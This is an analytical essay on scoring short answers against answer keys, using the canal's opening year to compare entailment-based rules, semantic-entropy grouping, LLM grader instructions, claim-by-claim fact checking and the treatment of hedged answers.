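Several philosophers have tried to make this idea precise by distinguishing the parts of a proposition's content from its other consequences. For example, "Eugénie attended" is part of "the canal opened in 1869 and Eugénie attended". "The canal opened in 1869 or in 1969" follows from "the canal opened in 1869" but does not seem to be part of it. One guiding principle, according to Fine's *Angellic Content*, is that "A or B" is not in general part of either A or B.

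Gemes (2007) gives one reason in *A Query about Logical Content*. If "A or B" were part of A, the truth of B would make A partly true. For example, the false answer "1871" entails "the canal opened in 1871 or Eugénie attended", which is true because she attended. It would be odd to call "1871" partly right because of her attendance.

The formal definition in Gemes (1997), in *A New Theory of Content II*, starts from the atomic sentences of a language, which are the ones not built out of simpler sentences. A relevant model of a sentence assigns "true" or "false" to exactly those atomic sentences that can affect its truth, in a way that makes the sentence true. X is then part of the content of Y if and only if:

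- X and Y are both contingent, so that neither is necessarily true or necessarily false;
- Y entails X; and
- every relevant model of X extends to a relevant model of Y, by giving values to further atomic sentences if necessary.

If an answer must be part of the key to get the mark, the first condition excludes "either the canal has opened or it hasn't". The requirement also excludes "1869 or 1969" when the key is "1869", provided the language has one atomic sentence for each year in which the canal might have opened. One relevant model of "1869 or 1969" then makes the sentence for 1869 false and the one for 1969 true. No extension of that model can make "1869" true, so "1869 or 1969" is not part of "1869", as intended.

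Unfortunately, the same argument excludes "in the 1860s", which in this language is a disjunction of ten atomic sentences. One of its relevant models makes only the sentence for 1861 true. The definition doesn't distinguish a natural range of years from an arbitrary pair.

A different choice of atomic sentences changes the result. Suppose they give the decade and the last digit separately, so that "1869" becomes "it opened in the 1860s, and in a year ending in 9". Then "in the 1860s" is part of the key, and "1869 or 1969" still is not. But "in a year ending in 9" is also part of the key, although it is a worse answer than "1869 or 1969", which entails it and leaves only two years open. A marking rule that accepts the weaker answer and rejects the stronger is hard to defend. One could also describe 1869 as the 869th year of the second millennium. "In the second millennium" would then be part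 of the key, although it is nearly as uninformative as "some time after the year 1000".

Miller considers such dependence on vocabulary a decisive objection. A language with the atomic sentences h and k can express exactly the same things as one with h and "h if and only if k", so he sees no reason why the choice should affect a statement's content. In his view, that content is everything that follows from the statement. "1869 or 1969" amounts to "if not in 1969, then in 1869", and someone who says "1869" without qualification has said that too. Even if he is right, this does not justify the reverse rule, because a grader can agree that "1869 or 1969" is part of the key's content and still consider it too little to earn the mark.

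*Replies to commentators* (Yablo, 2016) defines parts using ways of being true or false instead of atomic sentences. For a consequence B to be part of A, each way B could be true must be implied by some way A could be true, and the same must hold for the ways they could be false. "1869 or 1969" could be true because the canal opened in 1969. No way for "1869" to be true implies that, so the definition doesn't count "1869 or 1969" as part of "1869".

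The result for "in the 1860s" depends on whether there is one way to open in that decade or ten, one for each year. The decade is related to the year roughly as colour is to red, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* describes as a relation of increasing specification. Yablo counts being red and being green as different ways of being coloured, so by his standard "it is coloured" is not part of "it is red", and "in the 1860s" is not part of "1869". But in a passage from his book *Aboutness* that Miller quotes, ordering someone to eat pork chops counts as ordering her to eat pork, but not as ordering her to eat pork or human flesh. Pork chops seem to be related to pork much as 1869 is to the 1860s, which suggests that "in the 1860s" is part of "1869".

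Yablo also discusses whether "someone has broken in" is part of "Al has broken in". Gemes's definition implies that it is not, but Yablo is inclined toward both answers and does not settle the question. In *Aboutness*, a review of Yablo's book, Morton (2014) observes that the book's treatment of truthmakers (the ways of being true) is unfinished. This is a serious gap for marking answers, because the verdict on "in the 1860s" depends on how truthmakers are treated.

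One solution is to let the question determine the ways. Yablo does something similar with "She arrived at 3 pm exactly". He thinks people accept this even if she came five seconds late, because they are talking about time to the nearest minute. For "In which decade did the canal open?", the ways are decades, and "in the 1860s" names one. For "In what year did the canal open?", the ways are years, so an answer is part of the key "1869" only if 1869 is the one year it leaves open. This excludes both "in the 1860s" and "1869 or 1969". To be marked correct, an answer would have to entail the key as well as follow from it.

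## Scoring by two-way entailment

Under the two-way entailment rule, an answer A is correct if and only if A and the key K entail each other, which means the sets [A] and [K] must be identical. For the key "1869", the rule accepts "it opened in 1869" and rejects anything that leaves out part of the key or adds to it.

Seven of the eight answers about the canal fail because entailment is missing in at least one direction. Only "probably 1869" can pass, and only if "probably" merely expresses confidence. Four of the rejected answers are true, including "17 November 1869", which entails the key but adds the day and month.

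Two-way entailment never accepts a false answer if the key is true. It also rejects empty answers such as "some time after the year 1000", which the reverse rule accepts. However, an answer can be neither more nor less detailed than the key. If the key is "1869", a model that gives the correct full date fails.

### A test for grouping answers

The rule entered research on language models as a way to group a model's own answers by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wanted to measure how uncertain a model is about a question. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and add up the probabilities within each group. They then compute the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy:

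SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of group c. In their example, a model names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, a better reflection of how little the model wavers.

Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers using DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Two answers go into the same group only if the label is "entailment" in both directions. On 300 answers the researchers labelled by hand, this test was right 92.7% of the time for one benchmark and 95.5% for another.

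Grouping answers by meaning requires entailment in both directions because "means the same as" has to be symmetric and transitive. "1861" and "1869" each entail "in the 1860s", so a test that required entailment in only one direction could put all three in one group, even though "1861" and "1869" contradict each other.

Marking has no such need, because the key and the answer play different roles and nobody has to compare one model's answer with another's. If the test splits a group unnecessarily, the uncertainty score for that question is somewhat too high, but in marking the same mistake counts a right answer as wrong. Mismatches in detail are probably also more common in marking, since sampled answers come from one model following one instruction, while someone else wrote the key. Kuhn and colleagues marked answers by word overlap and used the entailment test only for grouping.

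The test can be too strict even for grouping answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The test put them in separate groups, so the method measured high uncertainty and wrongly predicted that the model was making the answer up. Similarly, if a model asked about the canal answers "1869" half the time and "17 November 1869" the other half, its semantic entropy is log 2, or 0.69, the same as if its answers were split evenly between 1869 and 1871.

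### A strict judge

Some graders nevertheless apply something close to the two-way rule. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces STEPSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its instructions for judging written final answers tell the grader, a language model, to be conservative and to refuse credit if one answer is "more vague, more generic, or only partially matching the ground truth". The grader then uses a checklist to look for missing or extra components, and gives the answer zero if unsure.

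Under these instructions, "in the 1860s" gets no credit. "17 November 1869" would probably get none either, because the day is an extra component that the key lacks. The best models scored 38.29% on the problems with written answers, with any true answer vaguer than the key counted as a failure.

This strictness makes more sense in mathematics than in history. If the question is "For which x does the inequality hold?" and the key is "x > 2", the answer "x > 3" contradicts the key, though it may look like a more specific version of it, because each is a full statement of which values satisfy the inequality. For reasoning steps, the same benchmark instead has the grader accept a stronger statement that includes the reference content, as under the one-way rule, and give credit when in doubt.

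People's idea of "the same meaning" is looser than two-way entailment. In an annotation study from *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), 73% of the pairs labelled as paraphrase or entailment were also labelled as differing in specificity. That figure includes one-way entailments, where such a difference is expected, but many paraphrases also differed in specificity, including one pair that every annotator considered a paraphrase.

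### Short and long versions of a correct answer

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured how an entailment model treats correct answers of different lengths. For each question, they took 20 sampled answers, kept those that a grader had marked correct, and paired the shortest with the longest. This produced 1,000 pairs, such as "Charles Darwin" and a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859.

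The entailment model estimated the probability that each answer in a pair entailed the other. These probabilities averaged 0.291 over both directions and all pairs. The researchers' own comparison method, which they call an operator, gave the same pairs an average of 0.801.

These numbers are on different scales: the first is a probability, and the second is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. On another 1,000 pairs, in which a language model replaced the correct fact with a wrong one (Alfred Wallace for Darwin, for example), the operator still averaged 0.45. That makes 0.45 a better baseline for the score of 0.801 than zero.

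The entailment model's low score is partly correct. "Charles Darwin" does not entail that the book came out in 1859, so the pair should fail a two-way test. But the longer answer does entail the shorter one, and a perfect entailment model would give that direction a probability of 1. If the longer answer entailed the shorter one in every pair, a perfect model's average would be at least 0.5. The actual average of 0.291 means that the model often gave even that direction a low probability.

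Hoche and colleagues also compared full sentences with bare keys, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris". The entailment model averaged only 0.265, even though the sentence in that example adds nothing to the key. Much of the trouble seems to come from comparing a sentence with a fragment, which a better entailment model could fix. Even a better model would have to reject the Darwin pair, because the rule requires it.

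The operator works differently. It reads the question together with one answer and turns them into a vector, then does the same for the other answer and compares the two vectors. Hoche and colleagues trained it on sets of three answers to the same question: an answer a marked correct, a second correct answer p and an incorrect one n. Training reduces the loss

max(0, s(a, n) − s(a, p) + 0.2),

where s is the similarity. The loss is zero once the two correct answers are more similar to each other, by at least 0.2, than the first is to the incorrect one.

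The operator therefore learns to treat all correct answers to a question as equivalent. Each of the 1,000 test pairs also consisted of two correct answers, though the questions differed from those in training, so the operator was trained to do nearly what the test measures. Answers marked correct are also not always equivalent, because the grader that labelled the training data compared them only with the key. If the key is "1869", the grader could mark both "17 March 1869" and "17 November 1869" correct, and the operator would learn to treat two contradictory dates as equivalent.

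Hoche and colleagues designed the operator for measuring uncertainty, and it helps with that. Semantic entropy is useful if it gives incorrect answers higher uncertainty scores than correct ones. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance of this rose from 0.610 with the entailment model to 0.726 with the operator, averaged over 18 combinations of models and benchmarks. The operator looks less promising for marking, which most often requires comparing a full sentence with a bare key. When the two matched, the operator's score averaged 0.574, not far above the 0.45 for contradictory pairs, so any cut-off between the two would probably misjudge many answers.

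### Equivalence relative to the question

A more direct fix is to check whether the answer and the key agree on what the question asked. They are equivalent relative to the question if they leave open the same cells of the partition described earlier. If the question is "In what year did the canal open?", "17 November 1869" and "1869" are equivalent because both leave open only the cell for 1869. "In the 1860s" leaves ten cells open, so it is not equivalent to either. If the question is "In which decade did the canal open?", all three answers are equivalent.

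Showing the grader the question is not enough to get this result. *Propaganda AI* (2025) does so but still asks whether one answer entails the other. The question helps the grader read "Paris" as a full sentence, but "1869" still doesn't entail "17 November 1869". Farquhar and colleagues used nearly the same wording, and their method still treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

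*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instead asks whether two responses give the same answer to the question. It counts them as the same if "yes" is at least as probable as "no". The purpose is again to group responses, but the same question could be used for marking. Farquhar and colleagues instruct the grader to judge whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one "within the context of the question". A grader could read this as requiring either two-way entailment or only the same answer to the question.

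Relative equivalence stops the grader from rejecting true additions, such as the exact date or Eugénie's presence, but it also makes the grader accept false ones. "17 March 1869" and "1869, built by a British company" both pass because 1869 is the only year they leave open.

If the key settles the question and adds nothing else, relative equivalence gives the same verdicts as the one-way rule with a consistency clause. For example, an answer leaves open only the cell for 1869 exactly when it is consistent and entails "1869". The two rules differ on the mismatched keys discussed earlier. If the question asks for the year and the key is "17 November 1869", relative equivalence accepts "1869", while the one-way rule rejects it. If the question asks for the date and the key is only "1869", relative equivalence rejects every date in that year, including the right one, while the one-way rule accepts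 them all.

If a question uses only the word "when", the grader must also decide whether the cells are years or days, and how it grades "17 November 1869" depends on that choice.

### Recording each direction

Another option is to keep the result for each direction instead of combining them into a single yes or no. The five labels of Dejl and colleagues do this. If the answer comes first and the key second, "first implies second" means that the answer implies the key, and "second implies first" means that the key implies the answer.

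Each scoring rule is then a choice of which labels earn the mark. The two-way rule accepts only "equivalent". The one-way rule accepts "equivalent" and "answer implies key", while the reverse rule accepts "equivalent" and "key implies answer". A researcher who has stored the labels can calculate the score under each rule without grading the answers again.

Dejl and colleagues use the labels to measure how much of the information in a set of source texts a response covers. They convert "equivalent" into two entailments and each "implies" label into one, and do not use "contradictory" and "neutral". A statement in the sources counts as covered if something in the response entails it, directly or through a chain of entailments. Their score therefore follows the one-way rule. A response that says "17 November 1869" covers a source that says "1869", but one that says "in the 1860s" does not.

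The labels distinguish "in the 1860s" from "1871", which the two-way rule treats the same. They don't distinguish a true addition from a false one, since both full dates receive "answer implies key". They also don't distinguish a decade from a millennium, since the key implies both. Their accuracy depends on the grader that assigns them. Dejl and colleagues found that their language model was poor at comparing quantities in different units and gave it a conversion tool.

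### Accepting either direction

The most lenient repair accepts entailment in either direction. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) uses it to mark solutions to puzzles in which a model must work out a hidden explanation by asking questions. A language model judges whether the answer entails the key, is neutral towards it or contradicts it, then judges the key against the answer in the same way. The answer counts as correct if at least one direction is an entailment and neither is a contradiction. The researchers accept one-way entailment because such an answer is often a correct solution that omits minor details.

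The table applies this rule and relative equivalence to the canal answers.

| Answer | Label | Same answer to "In what year?" | Either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the 1860s" | Key implies answer | No | Accepted |
| "17 November 1869" | Answer implies key | Yes | Accepted |
| "17 March 1869" | Answer implies key | Yes | Accepted |
| "1869, with Empress Eugénie present" | Answer implies key | Yes | Accepted |
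| "1869, built by a British company" | Answer implies key | Yes | Accepted |
| "1869 or 1870" | Key implies answer | No | Accepted |
| "probably 1869" | Equivalent or neutral | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading |
| "1871" | Contradictory | No | Rejected |

The either-direction rule stops the grader from rejecting an answer merely because it is coarser or finer than the key, but it has the weaknesses of both the one-way rule and the reverse rule. It accepts false dates within 1869 as well as "some time after the year 1000". The ban on contradictions excludes neither kind of answer. Like SimpleQA's similar condition, the ban is logically redundant for consistent answers and mainly catches cases where the grader's two judgements conflict.

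Farquhar and colleagues had already used a similar check to group claims from biographies, because DeBERTa missed too many entailments. The groups can depend on the order of the answers, since the procedure compares each new answer only with the first member of a group. "1861" and "1869" can both join a group that starts with "in the 1860s", but if "1869" comes first, "1861" has to start a new group. Marking against a fixed key avoids this problem.

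The rule also rejects true answers that both omit a detail of the key and add one. It accepts "in the 1860s", which only omits something, and "1869, with Empress Eugénie present", which only adds something. But it rejects "in the 1860s, with Empress Eugénie present", because neither this answer nor the key entails the other and both judgements are therefore neutral. An explanation several sentences long can easily omit one detail and add another, so this may happen often with the puzzles for which Echarghaoui and colleagues adopted the rule.

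## Answers that add claims the key does not contain

The one-way rule gives "1869, built by a British company" full marks, and the two-way rule gives it none. Each rule gives "1869, with Empress Eugénie present" the same score as the first answer, although the claim about Eugénie is true and the claim about the builder is false. To score the two answers differently, a grader has to separate the part that responds to the question from the added claims, and then apply some policy to those claims.

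### Separating the answer from the surplus

In these examples, it is easy to separate the answer from the added claim. "The canal opened in 1869" answers the question, and "a British company built it" is an added claim. "17 March 1869" adds the claim that the canal opened on 17 March.

The line is harder to draw when a question can have several correct answers. In *CFMatch*, a forerunner of PEDANTS, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about which insect family commonly has protective colouring. The key is "beetle", and they mark "beetle and formicidae" (ants) as incorrect. The key doesn't entail the ants, but they are part of the response to the question. Bulian and colleagues' human raters accepted a similar answer. The question was which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, the key was "HIV/AIDS", and the answer was "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive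 medication". The keys alone give no reason to treat the two cases differently. The raters presumably accepted the second answer because they knew, or could read, that such drugs weaken the immune system.

A cruder method is to keep only the first sentence of each answer, as Ellinger and Groh (2026) do for some comparisons in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* to reduce the effect of differences in verbosity. The method removes a second sentence about Eugénie but leaves "1869, built by a British company" intact.

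Models often add claims that the key does not contain, though nobody seems to have measured how often. When Li and colleagues annotated 250 answers from three models by hand, 52.4% were correct with additional information. One answer was "Elizabeth Hartman played the role of Selina D'Arcy" where the key was "Selina D'Arcy". But they picked these answers from cases on which versions of their automatic graders disagreed, and answers in such cases probably add information more often than usual. The models also date from 2022 and 2023.

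More recently, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 answers from three small models to 300 questions with short keys. A human annotator found no factual error in 499 of the answers, but a model trained to judge entailment classified 468 of those 499 (94%) as not entailed by the key. That figure overstates how often the answers added claims, because such models often fail when they compare a bare key with a full sentence. Still, 258 of the 900 answers reached a length limit of 96 or 128 tokens (roughly 70 to 100 words), which is far more than a name or a year requires.

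### Ignoring the surplus

The simplest policy is to ignore extra claims unless they contradict the key. Haas and colleagues wrote this policy into the grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified, under which only the direct answer matters, and extra information and corrections to the question don't affect the grade.

They added the rule after a stress test of the original SimpleQA grader. They collected answers from several models, had the grader mark each one ten times with high randomness, and read the answers whose marks varied most. One question asked who was governor of the Indian state of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949. The key is "Sri Prakasa". The model named him, then added that he served until 27 May 1950 and that the period in question fell within his tenure.

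The added date probably confused the grader because it seems to conflict with the question, which a reader could take as giving the governor's whole term. The key is only a name, so the date doesn't conflict with it. Under the new rule, the answer is correct whichever year he left office, so the grader doesn't need to determine the year.

"1869, built by a British company" is also correct under this policy, as is "17 March 1869". The argument for it is that a benchmark question tests one fact, so the mark should depend only on whether the model gets that fact right. A long answer and a short one get the same mark if both give the right year. The policy is also simple to apply, since the grader needs only the question, the key and the answer.

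The obvious objection, as with the one-way rule, is that answers with false detail earn full marks. Direct questions about builders may expose some of these errors, but they would miss the case where a model names the right builder when asked and still adds a wrong one to an answer about something else.

Human quiz judges are sometimes stricter than the direct-answer rule. Li and colleagues describe a *Jeopardy!* clue that quotes a speech about the promised land, with the key "Martin Luther King". A contestant answered "Martin Luther King in 'I had a dream'". The judges accepted this, then reversed their ruling because the quoted words come from a different speech. The direct-answer rule would have counted the answer as correct.

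### Penalising surplus that misleads or is excessive

Bulian and colleagues try to penalise bad additions without penalising good ones. By their definition, an answer is a good replacement for the key if it meets two conditions, both judged in light of the question and the passage that contains the answer:

1. It contains at least as much relevant information as the key and omits none of the key's relevant information.
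2. It contains no misleading or excessive superfluous information that the key lacks.

The word "relevant" makes the first condition more flexible than entailment. If the question asks only for the year, "1869" can replace the key "17 November 1869", which the one-way rule doesn't allow. If the question asks for the date, the definition is asymmetric, so "17 November 1869" can replace "1869" but not the reverse.

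The second condition is less precise. "1869, built by a British company" should fail because the claim about the builder is false and so misleading. Whether "1869, with Empress Eugénie present" passes depends on what counts as excessive. One remark hardly seems excessive, though a page about the ceremony would be. If a series of answers adds one small remark at a time, each answer can be a good replacement for the one before it, even though the last is not a good replacement for the first. Marking avoids this problem by comparing every answer with the key.

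The instructions for raters were stricter than the definition in one respect. Raters were mainly asked whether the new answer conveys at least the same information without "any misleading or superfluous information". Taken literally, that would rule out the remark about Eugénie as superfluous, even if it is not excessive. In practice the raters were fairly generous. They accepted "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer" where the key was "a computer", and they judged 55% of the answers that didn't match a key exactly to be equivalent to it. They also agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's α was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

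That agreement may not carry over to false additions. The raters could read the Wikipedia passage from which the systems had copied their answers, so most of the added detail they saw was at least consistent with that source. Bulian and colleagues then used the ratings to train an automatic grader. They gave it the question, the key and the answer, but not the passage, because including the passage had slightly lowered its accuracy. In a small experiment with models that write their own answers, the grader generally accepted additional details, such as a middle name or a more exact date, even though they might be false. Without a source to check against, it nearly ignored added details, so the second condition had little effect.

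The same difficulty affects graders based on newer language models. Under the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), an answer is incorrect if it "adds a false claim", but the grader receives only the question, the key and an answer extracted from the model's response. If the extracted answer includes the claim about the British company, the mark depends on whether the grader can identify who built the canal, so a researcher could raise a model's score by switching to a grader that is less accurate about history.

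Penalising extra claims also risks marking down true and useful detail. Someone who asks when the canal opened may well find the exact day useful. The definition allows additional relevant information, but a cautious grader that can't verify a detail may reject it anyway.

### Rejecting what the key cannot verify

Ellinger and Groh apply that caution to finer answers. They train models to answer less specifically when unsure, and test them mainly on when and where well-known people were born and died. The keys come from Wikidata, a public database. They count an answer that is true but coarser than the key as correct, and a finer answer as incorrect because the extra detail cannot be checked against the key.

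With the key "1869", this policy accepts "in the 1860s" and rejects both "17 March 1869" and "17 November 1869". A second score in the same study gives −1 to an incorrect answer and 0 to an abstention, so a model that gave the exact date of the opening would score lower than one that abstained.

The rule is easier to defend for the data it was written for. Wikidata usually has a full birth date for recent people, but may have only a year or a century for ancient ones. If a model gives an exact birth date for someone whose entry has only a year or a century, it has probably made the date up. The key "1869", by contrast, lacks a day only because its writer stopped at the year.

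A more exact key would remove the problem. With "17 November 1869" as the key, the rule accepts the full date, "1869" and "in the 1860s", and rejects "17 March 1869". Like the reverse rule, it then never accepts a false date if the key is true. It is also harder to exploit, because a fixed hierarchy of days, years, decades and centuries does not include answers such as "1869 or 1969". However, someone has to find the most exact known answer to every question.

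"1869, built by a British company" gets full marks even under this policy, because Ellinger and Groh use a program that extracts the date and compares only that with the key. Their rule penalizes finer detail on the point in question but ignores separate facts.

Extending the rule to every kind of surplus produces what Valjakka and colleagues call reference faithfulness. They contrast it with factual correctness. Both criteria decide whether an answer counts as a hallucination:

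- Under **reference faithfulness**, it does if the key fails to support at least one of its claims.
- Under **factual correctness**, it does if at least one of its claims contradicts the key, or is specific, checkable and false.

The answer about the British company is a hallucination under both criteria, like their example "Paris, founded in 1887" for the capital of France. The answer about Eugénie is a hallucination only under reference faithfulness, because she was present but the key does not include this.

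The researchers gave the same 900 answers to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with instructions for each criterion. Under reference faithfulness, the model wrongly flagged 266 of the 499 answers in which the annotator had found no error, or 53%. Under factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 56, or 11%. Elaboration beyond the answer key caused much of the difference. When they removed it from a set of answers, the false-alarm rate under reference faithfulness fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

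However, the stricter criterion caught more real errors. Of the 401 answers that contained an error, GPT-5-mini missed 13 under reference faithfulness and 60 under factual correctness. A grader judging factual correctness has to recognise that a claim is false, so it will miss some errors that a grader flagging every unsupported claim would catch.

Graders also differed in how literally they followed the instructions. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were told to flag any claim the key did not support and to use no outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 error-free answers, but Claude flagged only 84. Claude seems to have let many true additions pass. Two benchmarks with the same written policy could therefore apply different policies in practice if they use different graders.

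Reference faithfulness makes more sense when the model is supposed to take its answer from a document. The instructions in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) treat a response as hallucinated if the supplied text does not support every detail, even if everything else is correct. This includes claims that are more specific than the text. If the text gives only the year a canal opened, a model that adds the day did not get the day from the text. A one-word answer key is different because it isn't meant to contain everything true about the canal.

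### Checking each claim

The remaining policy is to find out whether the surplus is true. Methods for this come from work on longer texts. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a measure that splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each, and looks up every one in a chosen source. The score is

precision = claims the source supports ÷ all claims in the text.

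*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how the method developed. FActScore's way of extracting claims worked only for biographies. A successor, SAFE, covered other subjects and added steps to clarify vague references and discard irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues objected that the last step also discarded many checkable claims. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims.

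These methods remain in use. *It's All Training* (2026) applies FActScore to models' descriptions of 500 subjects from Wikipedia. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, which sends each claim to a search engine and compares it with the results.

Sources support one of the two claims in "1869, built by a British company", so its precision is 1/2. "1869" alone scores 1, as does "1869, with Empress Eugénie present". But precision can't replace a comparison with the key. The answer "1871, when L'Aigle was the first ship through, with Empress Eugénie on board" scores 2/3 because two of its three claims are true. That is higher than the 1/2 for the answer with the right year and the wrong builder. The method assumes that all atomic facts are equally important, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, but the year matters most in an answer to "When did the canal open?"

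The remedy is to report both whether the answer matches the key and what share of its extra claims are true. The table compares this policy with the others.

| Answer | Ignore surplus | Penalise misleading or excessive surplus | Reject finer answers | Check each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 November 1869" | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Correct; 1 of 1 surplus claims true |
| "17 March 1869" | Correct | Incorrect, if the grader knows the date | Incorrect | Correct; 0 of 1 true |
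| "1869, with Empress Eugénie present" | Correct | Correct, unless the remark is excessive | Correct | Correct; 1 of 1 true |
| "1869, built by a British company" | Correct | Incorrect, if the grader knows the builder | Correct | Correct; 0 of 1 true |

Only the last policy reliably separates the two true additions from the two false ones while still recording that all four answers have the right year. But its scores depend on how claims are counted. "17 March 1869" could be one false claim, or a true claim about the year and a false one about the day. A model can also offset an error by adding claims that are easy to get right. If the answer about the British company also says that the canal is in Egypt and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, its overall precision rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

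Precision alone also favours models that say little. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can raise its score by abstaining often or by stating fewer facts. *It's All Training* therefore reports the average number of facts beside the score, since a model that makes more specific claims gives the checker more to test. VeriScore instead combines precision with a measure of how much the answer covers:

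recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1,

where K is the typical number of supported claims in models' answers on the subject. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. *Beyond Precision* (2026) refines the idea by giving more weight to important facts when it measures recall.

This is sensible for a biography but less so for a question about a year. If K is 2, the plain answer "1869" has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3, while "1869, with Empress Eugénie present" has an F1 of 1. The formula therefore rewards a model for adding an unrequested remark. For short questions, it seems better to report precision and the number of surplus claims separately.

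Some claims can be neither confirmed nor refuted. Suppose a model adds that the morning of the opening was cloudy and no source mentions the weather. FActScore counts the claim against the model because the source doesn't support it. But the checker in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) marks vague, unverifiable and even partially true claims as true, to flag only clear falsehoods. Sources can also disagree, perhaps over whether the canal opened on 16 or 17 November, though FActScore assumes they don't.

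Checking every claim also takes more work. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) notes that systems that do this usually need several calls to a language model, along with retrieval of sources. The descriptions in *It's All Training* typically contain 5 to 25 facts each, so scoring a thousand of them requires thousands of separate verdicts. A question meant to test one proposition ends up testing many, most of which the benchmark's designers neither chose nor checked for difficulty. Two models that answer the same question may also be judged on different claims, depending on what each one added.

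Long answers are also harder to judge reliably. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the three best automatic graders disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

One compromise is to check only for errors about what was asked. FactForm, a grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), does this. It treats a more specific answer as a match if the answer is consistent with the key, then reduces most of the score to a quarter if the answer makes a false statement about the point in question. On a question about the date, "17 March 1869" would lose marks if the grader noticed the error, but "1869, built by a British company" would not, because the question is not about the builder.

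FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, roughly four times as much as a grader that sees only the key. Much of its advantage came from correct answers that were missing from the keys. On answers labeled in the benchmark as matching a key, a simple key-only grader was more accurate. FactForm is also not designed to check separate facts. It retrieves evidence using only the question, so that a model's answer can't influence what it finds. A search for when the canal opened may therefore not find anything about who built it.

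## Hedged answers and answers that name several candidates

"1869, though some say 1871" contains the key and adds a claim, like the answers about Eugénie and the British company. But here the added claim gives an alternative answer. People call this hedging, and they use the same word for "probably 1869" and "1869 or 1870", which are logically quite different.

### Three kinds of hedge

"Probably 1869" expresses doubt about a complete answer. On the usual reading, "probably" indicates how confident the speaker is and doesn't change the content of the answer. Ellinger and Groh treat words like "probably" and "I think" this way, and they point out that such words don't show which part of an answer is in doubt. Someone who says "probably March 10, 1879" may be unsure of the day, the month or the year.

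"1869 or 1870" is a **disjunction**, a statement that at least one of several alternatives is true. It doesn't have to express doubt. An archivist who has seen a document with a smudged date might be certain that the canal opened in one of those two years. The answer is less specific than the key, just as "in the 1860s" is.

"1869, though some say 1871" is a **main answer with a rival**. It gives 1869 as the answer and adds that some people disagree. "Some say 1871" is true if anyone has ever said 1871, whatever the real year was, so it doesn't conflict with the key. "1869, though it could have been 1871" is closer to "probably 1869", but also gives the most likely alternative.

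If a hedge doesn't change the content of an answer, a grader can mark the content and measure the doubt separately. Wei and colleagues did this for SimpleQA by asking models for their best guess and a percentage confidence in it. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the questions where it gives 75% confidence. For the models they tested, stated confidence was consistently higher than accuracy.

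Doubt expressed in words is harder to measure, because readers don't agree on how likely "probably" is. Yeh and colleagues represent a hedged statement as a distribution over the probabilities readers might take from it. The distribution's mean gives the typical reading, and its concentration shows how closely readers agree.

### The same hedges under four sets of instructions

SimpleQA's grading instructions allow hedging and guessing if the answer includes the whole key and nothing incorrect. In effect, the grader ignores expressions of doubt and marks the rest of the answer. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is therefore correct. The instructions count "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" as incorrect, although a statement about what may be the case is, strictly speaking, compatible with the key.

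Ignoring the hedge works only when the answer has one candidate. In another example from SimpleQA's grading instructions, a model answers that the names of Barack Obama's children are either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The grader is supposed to mark this incorrect, presumably because "it could be Malia and Jackie" becomes false without the hedge. But the model claimed only that one of the three pairs was right, which is true. Under SimpleQA's definitions, the answer should count as not attempted, since it neither commits to the answer in the key nor contradicts it.

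Under the instructions, a model that names Malia but isn't sure about the other child does get that grade. The list of three pairs gets a worse grade, even though it is also true and is more informative, because every pair includes Malia and the list narrows the second name to three possibilities.

Hedging can also improve a grade. The answer that admits doubt about the second child counts as not attempted, whereas "Malia" alone is incorrect.

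Haas and colleagues changed the rule for lists in SimpleQA Verified. A response may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one as the most likely, and the grader then marks that one. A response that never commits counts as not attempted. They added "I'm not sure which one" to the end of the list of three pairs and moved it to that category.

The change can considerably affect the score of a model that often gives lists. If the 60 coarser answers in the earlier F-score example were pairs of years instead of decades, counting them as not attempted rather than incorrect would raise the score from 40% to 57%.

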